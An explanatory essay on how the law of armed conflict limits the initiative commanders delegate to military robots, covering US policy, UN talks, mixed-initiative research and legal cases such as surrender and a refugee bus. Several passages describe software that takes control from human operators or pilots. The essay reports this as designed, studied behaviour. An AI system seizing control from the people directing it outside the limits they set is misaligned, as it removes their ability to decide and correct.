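# The law of armed conflict and how much initiative military operators give autonomous robots

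## Military robots, their operators and the law of armed conflict

Before a patrol leader sends a ground robot forward with ammunition and water, the leader must decide whether it may choose its own route to the forward position or must keep to the track drawn on the map. If the robot chooses its own route, it can go around a fresh crater while the radio link is down. It could also go through a farmyard where a family is sheltering, a route the leader would have ruled out immediately. Armed forces face such decisions with weapons as well as supply vehicles. These are decisions about *delegation*, which means letting another person or a machine decide something within stated limits.

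*Autonomy* is a robot's capacity to carry out a function without human input, and *initiative* is the freedom a person gives it to start, change or refuse an action without an instruction. The *operator* tasks or supervises the robot during a mission. The *commander* holds legal authority over the mission and decides what to delegate. In a small unit one person may do both jobs, as the patrol leader does here. The *law of armed conflict* (LOAC), which many lawyers call international humanitarian law, is the international rules on how the parties to a war may fight it. These rules impose duties on states and people, but not on robots.

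### What the robots do, and what a person still approves

Military robots vary widely. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) objects to debates that treat all "military AI" as one thing, and sorts systems by role: decision support, weapons, logistics and mission support, and office administration. Among weapons, it distinguishes "last mile" targeting, where software guides a weapon that has limited autonomy or has lost its link to the operator, from systems that run a whole engagement alone and from swarms. These distinctions are useful because what a person does differs so much from one kind of system to the next.

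Ground robots have been used most heavily in Ukraine. Since 2024 Ukrainian brigades have sent small tracked and wheeled vehicles to carry supplies, bring back the wounded, lay and clear mines and, less often, fire machine guns. An operator usually drives the vehicle over a video link from a shelter well behind it, so a person controls each turn and, on an armed vehicle, each burst of fire. Operators have also carried out assaults with no soldiers at the front. In December 2024 the Khartiia brigade reported one near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, using ground robots and small drones, and in July 2025 the Third Assault Brigade reported taking prisoners in another.

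Attack drones have moved further toward autonomy. Jamming often cuts the radio link in the last few hundred meters of a flight, so makers on both sides have added software to finish the flight. The operator marks a target on the video image, and the drone then tracks it and steers itself to impact. A person has approved the target, but nobody can call off the strike once the link is lost.

Crews of defensive guns give their approval even earlier. The US Navy's Phalanx, in service since 1980, can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile by itself once the crew has switched it to automatic. The crew has no time to approve each shot when a missile is a few seconds away, so it approves the automatic mode and the period of its use in advance.

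It is hard to establish how many weapons now attack people without a human choosing the target. ABC News (2026), in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, reported activists' view that armed drones able to strike independently have been used in select instances but not widely rolled out. Activists who want binding rules have reason to stress the danger, so their admission that use is not yet widespread deserves some weight. Outsiders also cannot tell much from a wreck, because a drone may carry software for finding targets but fly with that function switched off.

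Software that helps staff pick targets contributes to many strikes, though it is not itself a robot. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, from NOTUS, describes American forces using commercial language models to analyze data and identify likely targets in the war with Iran. Early in that war, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that was labeled a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, proposes that governments treat such software as a weapon system in its own right.

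The United States is organizing for wider use of military robots by planning a new Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the command, and that an internal memo exactly two months later set near-term deadlines for firming up the plan.

### Three legal principles, and rules of engagement

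The main written source for the law on attacks is Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. The United States signed but never ratified it, though American forces accept the core of the three principles below as binding.

*Distinction* (Articles 48, 51 and 52) requires the parties to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting.

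*Proportionality* (Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii)) forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates.

The rule on *precautions in attack* (Article 57) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose means and methods that spare civilians as far as feasible. They must call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive, and they must warn civilians where circumstances permit. The duty to verify is meant to prevent errors like the strike on the Iranian school.

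None of these articles mentions machines, but each limits what a commander can leave to one. Article 57 also covers more than weapons. It opens with a duty to take constant care to spare civilians in the conduct of military operations, and a supply run is a military operation even though it is not an attack. Liivoja (2025), in *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law*, argues that whenever the use of a technology could kill or injure civilians, the force must at least assess that use in light of this duty. The patrol leader's choice of a route that includes the farmyard is therefore a legal matter as well as a practical one.

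*Rules of engagement* are orders from a force's own authorities on when and how its members may use force, and they are often stricter than the law. For example, LOAC might allow a platoon to fire on an enemy observation post just across a border, while the rules of engagement forbid any shot over that border because the government does not want a second war. But no order can lawfully permit an attack that LOAC prohibits.

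Rules of engagement and LOAC also differ in how they change and who enforces them. A government can rewrite its rules of engagement overnight, usually keeps them secret, and treats a breach as disobedience. Treaties change over decades, and a grave breach of LOAC is a war crime that a foreign or international court may try. The US Department of Defense's official summary of its policy lists the law of war and the applicable rules of engagement as separate requirements for users of autonomous weapons. An engineer who programs both into a robot can therefore expect LOAC to stay nearly fixed, while the rules of engagement may change before the next mission.

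### Where in the chain the decision falls

The same official summary lists those who authorize the use of a weapon, those who direct its use and those who operate it. Delegating to a robot involves all of them, as well as others who did their part years before.

The manufacturer and the ministry that buys the robot determine what it can do. If it has no route-planning software, for example, a person has to plan its route. For a new weapon, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I then obliges a state party to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A headquarters plans the operation, passes down the rules of engagement and may reserve certain decisions for itself. It is assisted by legal advisers, whom Article 82 requires states to make available to commanders. Within these limits, the mission commander decides which of the robot's functions to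 use, in what area, for how long and, if the robot is armed, against what targets. The operator can usually tighten the commander's limits, for instance by taking manual control, but has no authority to loosen them.

In the supply robot example, the maker has given the robot a route planner, and the brigade's order might keep all unmanned vehicles out of one village. The patrol leader still has to decide whether to use the planner outside the village, and this remaining choice is the actual delegation decision. It can be small when people higher up have already decided a lot, or very large when they have decided nothing.

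Giving a task to a robot does not transfer legal responsibility to it. A Defense Department official told NOTUS that responsibility for lawful use rests with the human operator and the chain of command, not with the software. That is a statement of American policy, but it is consistent with LOAC, which places duties on those who plan, decide on and carry out attacks.

### The American directive

The best-known national policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The Pentagon first issued it in November 2012 and, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes, most recently updated it in January 2023. Its definitions depend on what the operator does. An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous one engages only targets that an operator has selected. A drone that flies its last few hundred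 meters alone toward a target its operator marked on a screen is therefore semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its software.

The central requirement of the Department of Defense directive is that designs let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive also requires rigorous testing of hardware and software, and senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive deliberately leaves "appropriate" open. In a 2018 paper for the UN expert talks, the US government described it as a flexible term whose meaning can vary by weapon, by setting and even by function within one weapon.

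The phrase does not mean that a human must approve each strike, though many people read it that way. An insider account of the 2023 revision in War on the Rocks, a defense commentary site, lists this belief among the myths about the directive, along with the belief that it bans some or all autonomous weapons. The Defense Department's own spokespeople have sometimes added to the confusion. The official who spoke to NOTUS said the department maintains in the directive that "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities." That may or may not be accurate as a description of practice, but it is hard to reconcile with the directive's actual requirement, which is for an appropriate level of human judgment and leaves open when a person exercises it. For example, a crew that switches a defensive gun to automatic has exercised judgment over the use of force without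 seeing any particular target.

The directive was under revision in 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, ordered an update within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year after that. It is not clear whether the department met the deadline, and commentary from that summer is based on the 2023 text. The memorandum calls for military AI to be "steerable" and "controllable," meaning that people can shape a system's internal behavior toward set objectives, monitor what it does and correct it. It also directs agencies to prevent companies from disabling or materially altering, without the government's approval, any system on which forces depend. Limits on a robot's behavior would then be set by the chain of command, or at least with its knowledge, rather than by a supplier acting alone.

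Critics disagree about what the revision should fix. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, identifies the gap as the lack of an agreed meaning for "autonomous weapons" and favors an update over a fresh start. The Arms Control Association, in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, points to the missing definition of human judgment. The Senate panel's bill would define it by requiring that a system have operator supervision, a way to intervene or stop it, a fail-safe return to manual control, adequate monitoring data, and records of how it selected its targets. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 version, told NOTUS that possible changes to the directive worry him less because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but that he would still like Congress to require by law that humans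 make decisions on the use of force.

The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, autonomous or otherwise, and this exclusion matters a good deal for robots like the patrol leader's. An unarmed vehicle that evacuates casualties can choose its route or its order of pickups without coming under the policy. The directive also does not apply to munitions that an operator guides by hand, which seem to include an attack drone that a person flies all the way to the target.

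### The United Nations talks

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular kinds of arms. On November 21, 2026, a conference in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons systems by 2028. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations on rules against machines killing without human control or accountability, but ABC News reported that their effort fell short. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

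Experts now have two years to draft a text, but nobody has settled its legal force. Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, and ABC News describes both countries as wanting more freedom to develop such weapons. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement," while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. Both descriptions are fair, because the states have moved from discussing whether to write a text to writing one but have promised nothing about what it will be.

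Meanwhile, states have endorsed many principles. Liivoja compares seven sets, including those of the United States, Britain, NATO and the UN expert group, along with a 2023 political declaration backed by about 60 states. None is binding. They overlap heavily on lawfulness, human responsibility and reliability, but differ in wording. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, lists three policy formulations among Australia's coalition partners, all based on the same law.

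Some of these principles also cover unarmed robots, because they apply to military AI in general. Britain has gone beyond principles with a defense ministry instruction, JSP 936, that requires staff to identify everyone an AI-enabled system affects, from service personnel and civilians to the targets of an attack, and to assess the impact on each. For a robot that collects casualties, these people would include the wounded soldier on board, the medics waiting for the vehicle, and people living along the route it chooses.

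## What initiative means for a robot and how it differs from autonomy

A robot with initiative may start, change or refuse an action. On a supply run, it might start a new task by turning aside to fetch a wounded soldier without being told to. It might change its planned route to get around a crater, or refuse a command by staying put when the operator steers it toward someone lying in the road. Some remotely driven robots already refuse commands in this way, slowing down or stopping when the driver steers them at an obstacle.

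Autonomy is a capacity and initiative is a permission, so a robot can have either without the other. Suppose two supply robots reach a crater while the radio link is down. The first has a route planner, but the patrol leader has ordered it to keep to the track. The second has the leader's permission to go around obstacles but has no route planner. Both stop and wait, so an observer could not tell the two cases apart, but they need different remedies. The patrol leader can get the first robot moving on the next run by changing the order, while someone has to write, install and test new software for the second. If the forward position runs out of ammunition in the meantime, an inquiry would look at the leader's order in the first case and at the purchase of the robot in the second.

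*Authority* is the right to decide and to let others decide. Suppose the brigade has closed a village to all unmanned vehicles, but the patrol leader forgets this and tells the robot to choose any route. The robot is able to drive through the village and has permission to, but the leader had no authority to give that permission. The robot does not gain any authority either, because the commander can still narrow or withdraw the permission.

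*Automation* is the older and narrower idea of a machine that carries out a set function by itself, such as an autopilot holding an altitude. Writers tend to speak of *autonomy* when the machine must choose among courses of action in conditions its designers did not specify. The boundary between the two is vague. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) describe research moving from how people interact with automation to how they team up with autonomous systems.

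Roboticists often define autonomy in a way that hides the difference between capacity and permission. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction*, report that their field predominantly defines it as the degree to which a robot operates without continuous supervision or intervention from a human operator. Both robots at the crater would score the same by this definition, because it measures only how much the human does. Kim, Anthis and Sebo would replace it with six forms of autonomy, and they separate what people do while the robot is running from what they did beforehand. This distinction is helpful for military use, where a commander may set every limit before the robot leaves and have no contact with it afterward.

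### When either side can take over

The research that deals most directly with initiative is called *mixed-initiative interaction*. Jiang and Arkin (2015), in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*, trace the term to a 1970 teaching program that could hold a dialogue with a student, and its use for robots to 1997. They define mixed initiative as a strategy in which humans and robots seize initiative from each other, or relinquish it, during a mission. Initiative here means an element of the mission that somebody controls, from steering the robot to choosing goals. An element counts as mixed only if both the human and the robot are allowed to take it over. In these terms, a patrol leader who lets a robot change its route has allowed it to seize the planning of its run.

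Jiang and Arkin classify systems by what the human and the robot share, when one takes over from the other, and how the handover happens.

Jiang and Arkin divide a mission into goal setting, planning and execution, then count the phases that both the human and the robot may control. If the human sets the goals and makes the plans while the robot only executes them, the count is zero and the system is "disjoint." If both may control every phase, the count is three.

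Robots differ in how they decide when to take over. A reactive system takes control when a sensor reading triggers it, as in an emergency stop. A deliberative system weighs the costs and benefits of stepping in, using a model of the task, the surroundings and the operator's state. Hybrid systems do both. *Toward Initiative-Decision Making for Distributed Human-Robot Teams* (Jiang and Odom, 2018) treats this timing as a research problem in its own right.

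The operator and the robot may coordinate a handover of control explicitly, for example with a warning before the robot takes the controls, or implicitly, with each anticipating the other. Implicit coordination works only if both have an accurate picture of the situation and of each other's job. Some systems switch between these methods as conditions change, and others transfer control without any coordination.

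Jiang and Arkin sorted 16 existing systems this way, all of which their makers had described as mixed-initiative. In eight of them, the human and robot shared none of the three phases. In one of these, built for searching collapsed buildings, the robot looked for victims while the human drove, and neither could take over the other's job. In others, the operator could interrupt the robot at any time, but the robot could never interrupt the operator. Seven systems shared a single phase, typically control of the robot's movement. Only one shared all three. Its robot was to read the operator's stress from heart activity and other bodily signals, and could abort the mission if it detected panic, although the human prevailed if the two disagreed.

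Jiang and Arkin think the one-sided systems fall short of the idea. A military commander might prefer them, because a robot that can take the controls away from a soldier is harder to keep "controllable" in the sense of the White House memorandum of June 2026. The taxonomy cannot settle this disagreement. The definition requires each member to be "authorized," but Jiang and Arkin do not discuss who may authorize them or what law would limit that authorization, even though a US defense agency paid for the work.

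### How a controller decides who should drive

Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, built and tested a controller that lets the robot's software take over from the driver. Britain's Ministry of Defence funded the work, though the test scenarios came from disaster response. The robot has two modes. In teleoperation the human drives with a joypad, and in autonomy the robot drives itself to a point the human clicks on a map. Either the human or the software can switch modes at any moment.

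The software makes its decision in the following steps:

1. A planner works out the best path to the goal on a clean map without unexpected obstacles, and from it the speed at which the robot ought to be moving. This is the "expert" against which the software judges whoever is driving.
2. The software subtracts the robot's actual speed from the expert's speed. The difference is the error, *e*.
3. It smooths the error over time, so that a brief pause does not count for much. Each new smoothed error is *E*(new) = 0.06 × *e* + 0.94 × *E*(old).
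4. It grades the smoothed error as small, medium or large, and notes whether the robot is moving forward, standing still or reversing.
5. If the error is large and the robot is not reversing, the software switches modes, whoever was in control. It sounds an alarm, announces the new mode in synthetic speech and shows a notice on the screen.

Errors count as large from around 0.07 meters per second, and the highest possible error is 0.1. If a robot that has been performing perfectly suddenly stops, the smoothed error passes 0.07 after 20 readings. Reversing is an exception because a driver who is backing up is probably trying to get out of a tight spot and should be left alone.

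Chiou and his co-authors chose the settings by replaying recordings of an earlier experiment, in which operators had done all the switching, and searching for the values that best reproduced the operators' choices. They dropped a simpler version, which switched whenever the error crossed a fixed threshold, because it was too intrusive in a pilot test.

They then ran two experiments. In the first, a simulation, 16 people drove a robot through an arena and back. Artificial sensor noise hampered the robot's own navigation in one area, and in another the operator had to compare drawings of rotated objects while driving. In the second, 12 people drove a real robot around a floor of a university building in search of "victims." A toy meerkat represented a live victim and a teddy bear a dead one. The table gives average completion times and the operators' ratings of their workload on a standard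 questionnaire, where a higher score means more effort.

| Who can switch modes | Simulation: time | Simulation: workload | Real robot: time | Real robot: workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (human drives throughout) | not compared | not compared | 366 s | 38.9 |
| Human only | 419 s | 43.6 | 328 s | 25.9 |
| Software only | 392 s | 28.9 | not tested | not tested |
| Human and software | 374 s | 33.2 | 350 s | 29.9 |

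In the simulation, runs were 44 seconds (about a tenth) faster when the human and the software shared the initiative than when the human alone had it. Some of the gain may come from practice, because the same people had done the human-only runs seven months earlier. The software also did very little when it shared control, making on average 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in a run, and none for four of the 16 people. The runs in which only the software could switch are better evidence that its timing was sound, because the operators' skill at switching could not help. Those runs were also faster than the human-only ones, although practice at driving could still account for part of the difference.

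The advantage disappeared with the real robot. Operators who did their own switching were clearly faster than those who drove throughout. Shared initiative fell between the two, but with 12 participants the differences were too small to distinguish it from either. The number of switches rose from about 9 per run to 15 because operators and software had begun to override each other. For example, an operator would edge closer to a hazard sign to read the letters. The software would detect a loss of progress toward the goal and switch to autonomy, and the operator would switch straight back. Many participants said they generally trusted the software but found it intrusive at times. Runs in which the software intervened more often took longer, which may mean that these conflicts slowed the runs or just that weaker drivers triggered more interventions.

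The operator and the software came into conflict because the operator had changed the goal and the software could not detect the change. This matters a good deal for military robots. A soldier who stops a vehicle to make sure that a figure in a doorway is not a civilian produces the same speed error as one who has stopped paying attention. The law on precautions may require that pause, and a controller of this kind would cut it short. Chiou and colleagues suggest software that infers the operator's intentions, and a handover that either side can contest. A later study with 20 operators in a simulator, *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (Chiou, McCabe and colleagues, 2021), found that trust in the shared system rose with experience.

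### Scales of delegation

The best-known scale for describing how much control a person has handed over to a machine has ten levels. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published it in 1978 for undersea vehicles. In its usual modern wording, the human does everything at level 1. At level 5 the computer carries out a suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. At level 10 it acts without regard to the human.

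Britain's scale for fighter pilots, PACT (Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks), came out of a Ministry of Defence project called the Cognitive Cockpit. Fighter pilots can lose consciousness under high acceleration or lose their sense of which way is up. *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, a 2002 conference paper by Taylor, Brown and Dickson, cites figures in which such disorientation accounted for a fifth of the US Air Force's most serious accidents from 1991 to 2000, with 60 deaths. One solution is a "safety net" that takes the controls from an incapacitated pilot. Operators accepted the idea only guardedly, and overriding the pilot's authority "proved hard to sell."

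The project therefore looked for levels of help short of full automation that a pilot could understand quickly and change easily. One part of the system assessed the aircraft's situation, and another estimated the pilot's condition from behavior and bodily signals such as brain activity. A third compared both with the mission plan and managed the division of tasks. The pilot would assign tasks to the computer much as to a skilled crew member, and the levels of autonomy would operate under plans the pilot had agreed to. The pilot kept authority over critical functions and delegated only the performance of tasks. But if the pilot blacks out, Taylor and colleagues want the computer to take control until the pilot recovers. This is the best case for letting a machine take the initiative, because the person who would normally decide cannot. A robot's operator who has been wounded would be in much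 the same position.

Levels are convenient, but a single number for a whole mission can conceal the decisions that matter most. Take two imaginary robots that collect casualties:

| Function | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Find the wounded | Person | Robot |
| Decide whom to collect first | Person | Robot |
| Choose the route | Robot | Person |
| Drive | Robot | Robot |
| Turn back if the route becomes dangerous | Robot | Person |

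Each robot performs three of the five functions, so a scale based on the robot's share of the work would give both the same middling score. But a medic who uses Robot A has delegated driving and navigation, while a medic who uses Robot B has let the robot decide which wounded soldier waits. Most commanders would want to know which of these they were approving. The score would also not show differences within a single function, such as whether Robot A chooses its route freely or proposes one and waits for approval.

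Aviation has run into the same difficulty. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, notes in its safety framework for aircraft automation that some organizations grade automation by levels while others recommend breaking it down by function. The functional breakdown suits military delegation better, because "level 6" for the whole evacuation is not a clear instruction. A level is still useful for a single task, where it can be stated as clearly as "the robot may reroute unless I veto it within 30 seconds."

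### Initiative in military robots

In the middle of an operation, a soldier would usually rather give a machine an order than list functions for it. *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context* (Holder, 2017), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes seven types of robot behavior, graded by how much the robot must work out for itself from what a person says. A type 1 robot follows a basic command, such as carrying an object from one point to another, and at most picks its own path. A type 2 robot must resolve vague references ("behind the parked car"), and a type 3 robot must turn a condition such as "covertly" into movements.

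Below type 4, the soldier still tells the robot what to do. A type 4 robot receives a goal, such as clearing a route before the unit departs, and must work out which tasks will achieve it. A type 5 robot can drop its assignment for something more urgent, such as recovering a casualty from its own side. A type 6 robot takes input from several people at once, and their wishes may conflict. A type 7 robot is given a role in the mission and can work for long periods without human input.

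Holder considers only types 4 and above a real test of whether a robot can act on intent, and connects them with "disciplined initiative," the military term for independent action within a commander's purpose. A robot that picks its own path between two points has a little latitude, but not enough to depart from its task. The seven types describe what a robot would need to be able to do, however, not what it should be allowed to do. A type 5 robot might be able to abandon an ammunition delivery to rescue a casualty, but a commander might still forbid it because the ammunition matters more.

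The framework barely addresses law. Rules of engagement appear only as an example of the "if X then Y" rules that soldiers already understand. Holder sets lethal force aside as not foreseen for the near future, but warns that it would greatly increase what a robot has to reason about, including harm to civilians and whether to capture or kill. The expectation that robots would not soon use lethal force now looks outdated, since activists have reported drones striking independently. Holder's robots can ask for clarification and report that a plan is failing, but none of the seven types covers refusing an order because it is unlawful.

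*A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots in Military Operations* (Young and Kott, 2016) describes a harder case, in which one soldier gives orders to a group of robots. In its example, an infantry platoon that has cleared a building moves on and leaves three to five small robots and a handful of fixed sensors to guard it instead of a squad. The robots need some initiative because the soldier in charge is still fighting elsewhere and the radio works badly through walls.

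Young and Kott compare several ways of coordinating a group of robots. A chief robot could make a plan and assign tasks to the rest. A human can easily follow this plan and review or change it, but the approach depends on communications that may fail. Each robot could instead react to what it senses nearby. That works without communications, but nobody can easily predict what the group will do, and a clever enemy could exploit it. The robots could also bargain. For example, each robot could score how well suited it is to patrol a stairwell, with lower scores being better. If one scores 15.3 and another 12.7, they agree that the second one goes. Bargaining combines some strengths of the other two approaches, though Young and Kott think a commander would find the result harder to understand and control.

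Delegating responsibly is awkward because the design that a commander can best understand is also the one that depends most on the link, while a robot needs initiative most when the link is down. Mixed designs, which add a planning layer on top of quick reactions, reduce this problem but don't remove it. Young and Kott also describe a middle way of giving orders, in which the soldier picks a prepared "play," as a sports coach would, and then decides which of its tasks to control in person and which to leave to the robots. This comes close to delegating by function. In experiments, controlling the robots still took so much skill and attention that units needed a dedicated soldier, whom some call the "Robotic NCO" (noncommissioned officer).

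Young and Kott devote only two short passages to law and ethics. They describe, without resolving, a dispute between people who worry about the legality of arming small robots and others who believe that well-designed robots could comply with the laws of war better than humans do. They also note that a force could send new rules of engagement to robots in the middle of an operation faster than to soldiers in the field. The survey draws heavily on work from 2009 and earlier, so its account of sensors and computing is out of date. Its discussion of the trade-off between predictability and independence is less dated, because that trade-off comes from the loss of communications rather than the limits of any particular machine.

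Researchers still seem to pay these questions little attention. The newest and widest review, *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026), covers 104 experimental studies of people working with AI, published between 2015 and 2025. About 12% concerned aviation, the military or defense. Performance was the most common subject, with 24 studies, followed by trust with 15. Eight studies were about autonomy and five about ethics. Three of the five ethics studies had a military setting, so the military is hardly neglected compared with other fields, but three studies are very few to base policy on. The review counts fairness, responsibility, privacy and safety as ethics, and has no category for the law of armed conflict.

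Kargarnovin and colleagues also count delegation, overrides and mixed initiative as "autonomy," so their figures don't separate studies of what a robot could do from studies of what people allowed it to do. They did not grade the studies for quality, because the methods varied too much. Their main conclusion is that teams work best when people can predict what the AI will do and can adjust how much they delegate as a task moves through its phases. Most of the robotics research behind such conclusions has studied only the person who supervises the robots. On a real mission, a robot's initiative also affects people who may never touch its controls, such as the headquarters staff who set its limits and the soldiers on foot beside it.

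## Which decisions the law of armed conflict lets a commander leave to a robot

LOAC places duties on people and does not list the decisions a machine may make. A commander can leave to a robot only the decisions that remain once those people have fulfilled their duties. How much remains varies by duty, from a good deal to almost nothing.

The rules on attack permit force against lawful targets but never oblige anyone to use it. An armed robot that refuses to fire may lose a battle, but it cannot breach these rules by refusing. If the robot starts an attack or switches to a new target, somebody must have satisfied the rules for that attack. A commander therefore needs much less legal justification for letting an armed robot refuse to fire than for letting it start an attack.

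### The duties one by one

The parties to a conflict must observe the principle of distinction at all times. The table lists the precautions in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, including the planner's duty to respect proportionality.

| Article | Duty | Who owes it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57(1) | Take constant care to spare civilians | Everyone conducting a military operation | Throughout |
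| 57(2)(a)(i) | Verify that the target is military | Those who plan or decide on the attack | Before the attack |
| 57(2)(a)(ii) | Choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm | Those who plan or decide on the attack | Before the attack |
| 57(2)(a)(iii) | Refrain from a disproportionate attack | Those who plan or decide on the attack | Before the attack |
| 57(2)(b) | Cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful | No one named; in practice, anyone able to stop it | For as long as someone can stop it |
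| 57(2)(c) | Warn civilians, if circumstances permit | No one named | Before the attack |
| 57(3) | Among targets of similar value, choose the one least dangerous to civilians | No one named | When choosing the target |

Article 57(4) adds a general duty to take reasonable precautions at sea and in the air.

The phrase "those who plan or decide" can apply to people of almost any rank. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, recounts that Switzerland and several other delegations criticized the phrase when states negotiated the treaty, because it might burden junior officers with decisions that senior officers should make. Most delegations wanted a single provision that would also cover close combat, where a junior commander may have to make very serious decisions. The phrase can therefore cover both a general who orders robots into a town and a patrol leader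 who switches one on.

The principle of distinction allows attacks only on lawful targets, and the duty to verify requires planners to do everything feasible to check that a target is lawful. Nathan Wood (2026) points out in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that in a war between regular armies, much of this consists of recognizing objects such as tanks and radars. An anti-tank weapon may do that well and still mistake a construction vehicle for a tank, so the planner has to know whether there are construction vehicles where the weapon is going. People are harder to classify, especially where fighters wear no uniform. Someone who calls in mortar strikes by phone may lose protection from attack, but looks like anybody else with a phone. Protocol I requires the attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and a cautious program would do the same until it had conclusive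 evidence. A commander can let a robot match what it senses to a description, but still has to choose the description and judge whether it is good enough for the place where the robot will operate.

More precautions may be feasible for a robot than for a soldier. The lawyer Masahiro Kurosaki, whom Jensen quotes, notes that LOAC cannot strictly demand that soldiers sacrifice their lives to protect civilians, whereas a force can risk a machine. If a robot could safely wait or move closer to see better, a commander would find it hard to defend letting it fire based on a guess.

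The choice of means and methods includes whether to use the robot at all, and a person must decide that. Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, imagines a commander comparing an anti-tank robot with attack helicopters. The helicopters might endanger fewer civilians on the roads, but she may need their pilots over the towns, where it is hardest to tell fighters from residents. Once she has chosen the robot, she can let it pick an angle of approach or a moment to fire that reduces the harm further.

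Proportionality is the hardest duty to hand over, because it requires comparing civilian harm with military advantage, and the two have no common unit. A robot might estimate the civilian harm quite well, for example by counting the people within the blast radius. But the military advantage depends on the wider plan. Destroying a bridge gives a large advantage while an enemy column is approaching it and a much smaller one once the column has crossed, and a robot beside the bridge may lack information about why the bridge mattered. A commander can make the comparison in advance and give the robot the result as a limit, such as "do not fire if anyone out of uniform is within 50 meters." The robot then decides only whether the condition holds. If the advantage shrinks, the commander has to tighten the limit or call off the attack.

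The depth of this assessment also depends on the situation. Corn (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, observes that a headquarters staff can deliberate over a planned strike, while soldiers in close combat must judge quickly, mostly about distinction. Corn sees no reason to demand more of a machine that replaces those soldiers.

The duty to cancel or suspend an attack most directly calls for initiative, because it can arise when the robot is already on its way. The text does not specify who must act, which makes this duty easier to share with a machine. Jensen would require every autonomous weapon to be able to break off an attack, whether the evidence comes from outside or from its own sensors. However, the duty applies only when the problem "becomes apparent," and a robot that cannot tell a bus from a truck will miss any problem that depends on the difference.

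A robot can deliver a warning and take a loudspeaker closer to a building than soldiers safely could. But a warning can ruin an attack that depends on surprise, and the commander knows how much a particular attack does. Applying Article 57(3) also requires the commander's knowledge. Suppose an attacker could cut a railway either at a station or in open country. Jensen accepts that choosing between targets inherently requires judgment. If the commander has already decided that both would serve equally well, though, a robot can check which has fewer people nearby.

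### A surrender, a bus and a wounded soldier

Suppose an operator marks an enemy soldier as the target, and the drone loses its link and flies on alone. The soldier then drops his rifle and raises his hands. Article 41 of Protocol I protects anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, as long as he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. The protection applies if the attacker recognizes the surrender or should recognize it. Wood emphasizes that the intention must be clear, so nobody has to guess at an enemy's state of mind. Machines can reliably recognize raised hands.

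If this drone cannot recognize a surrender, the legality of the strike depends on what the people using the drone could have known. Courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time, a principle called the Rendulic rule after a German general tried at Nuremberg. An operator who has lost the video cannot see the raised hands and can no more stop the drone than a gunner can recall a shell, so there is probably no breach at the moment of impact. If the link were still working, the operator would have to break off the attack.

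The comparison with a shell gets weaker the longer the robot is out. Anyone is unlikely to surrender during a shell's ten-second flight, but an armed ground robot that holds a trench for two days may well encounter someone who wants to, as the prisoners taken in the Third Assault Brigade's robot assault of July 2025 suggest. A commander who sends out such a robot with no means of recognizing surrender can foresee, before it leaves, that it might fire on someone who is surrendering. The safest course is to give it those means or to block it from firing on people when no human is watching.

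Miller's commander has sent her anti-tank robot to attack on a stretch of road after finding the road free of civilians and judging the attack proportionate. An hour later, a bus full of refugees drives up behind an enemy tank. Anyone supervising the robot must stop it as soon as it is apparent that the harm would be excessive. If nobody is supervising, either the robot must detect the bus and hold its fire, or the commander must have allowed for such a bus in advance. She can confine the robot to parts of the road far from towns and to hours with little traffic, and put up roadblocks. If the attack would be unlawful without supervision, she must also instruct the robot to stop attacking when jamming cuts its link to the supervisor.

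A commander can easily let the robot decide to hold fire, but letting it decide to resume is riskier, because by the time it has a clear shot, the bus may have stopped and its passengers may be walking along the road. Article 57 does not address who may resume a suspended attack. Since resuming exposes civilians to the same danger as starting, the decision should be made by someone with the authority to order the original attack, unless the limits that person set for the robot already covered the new situation.

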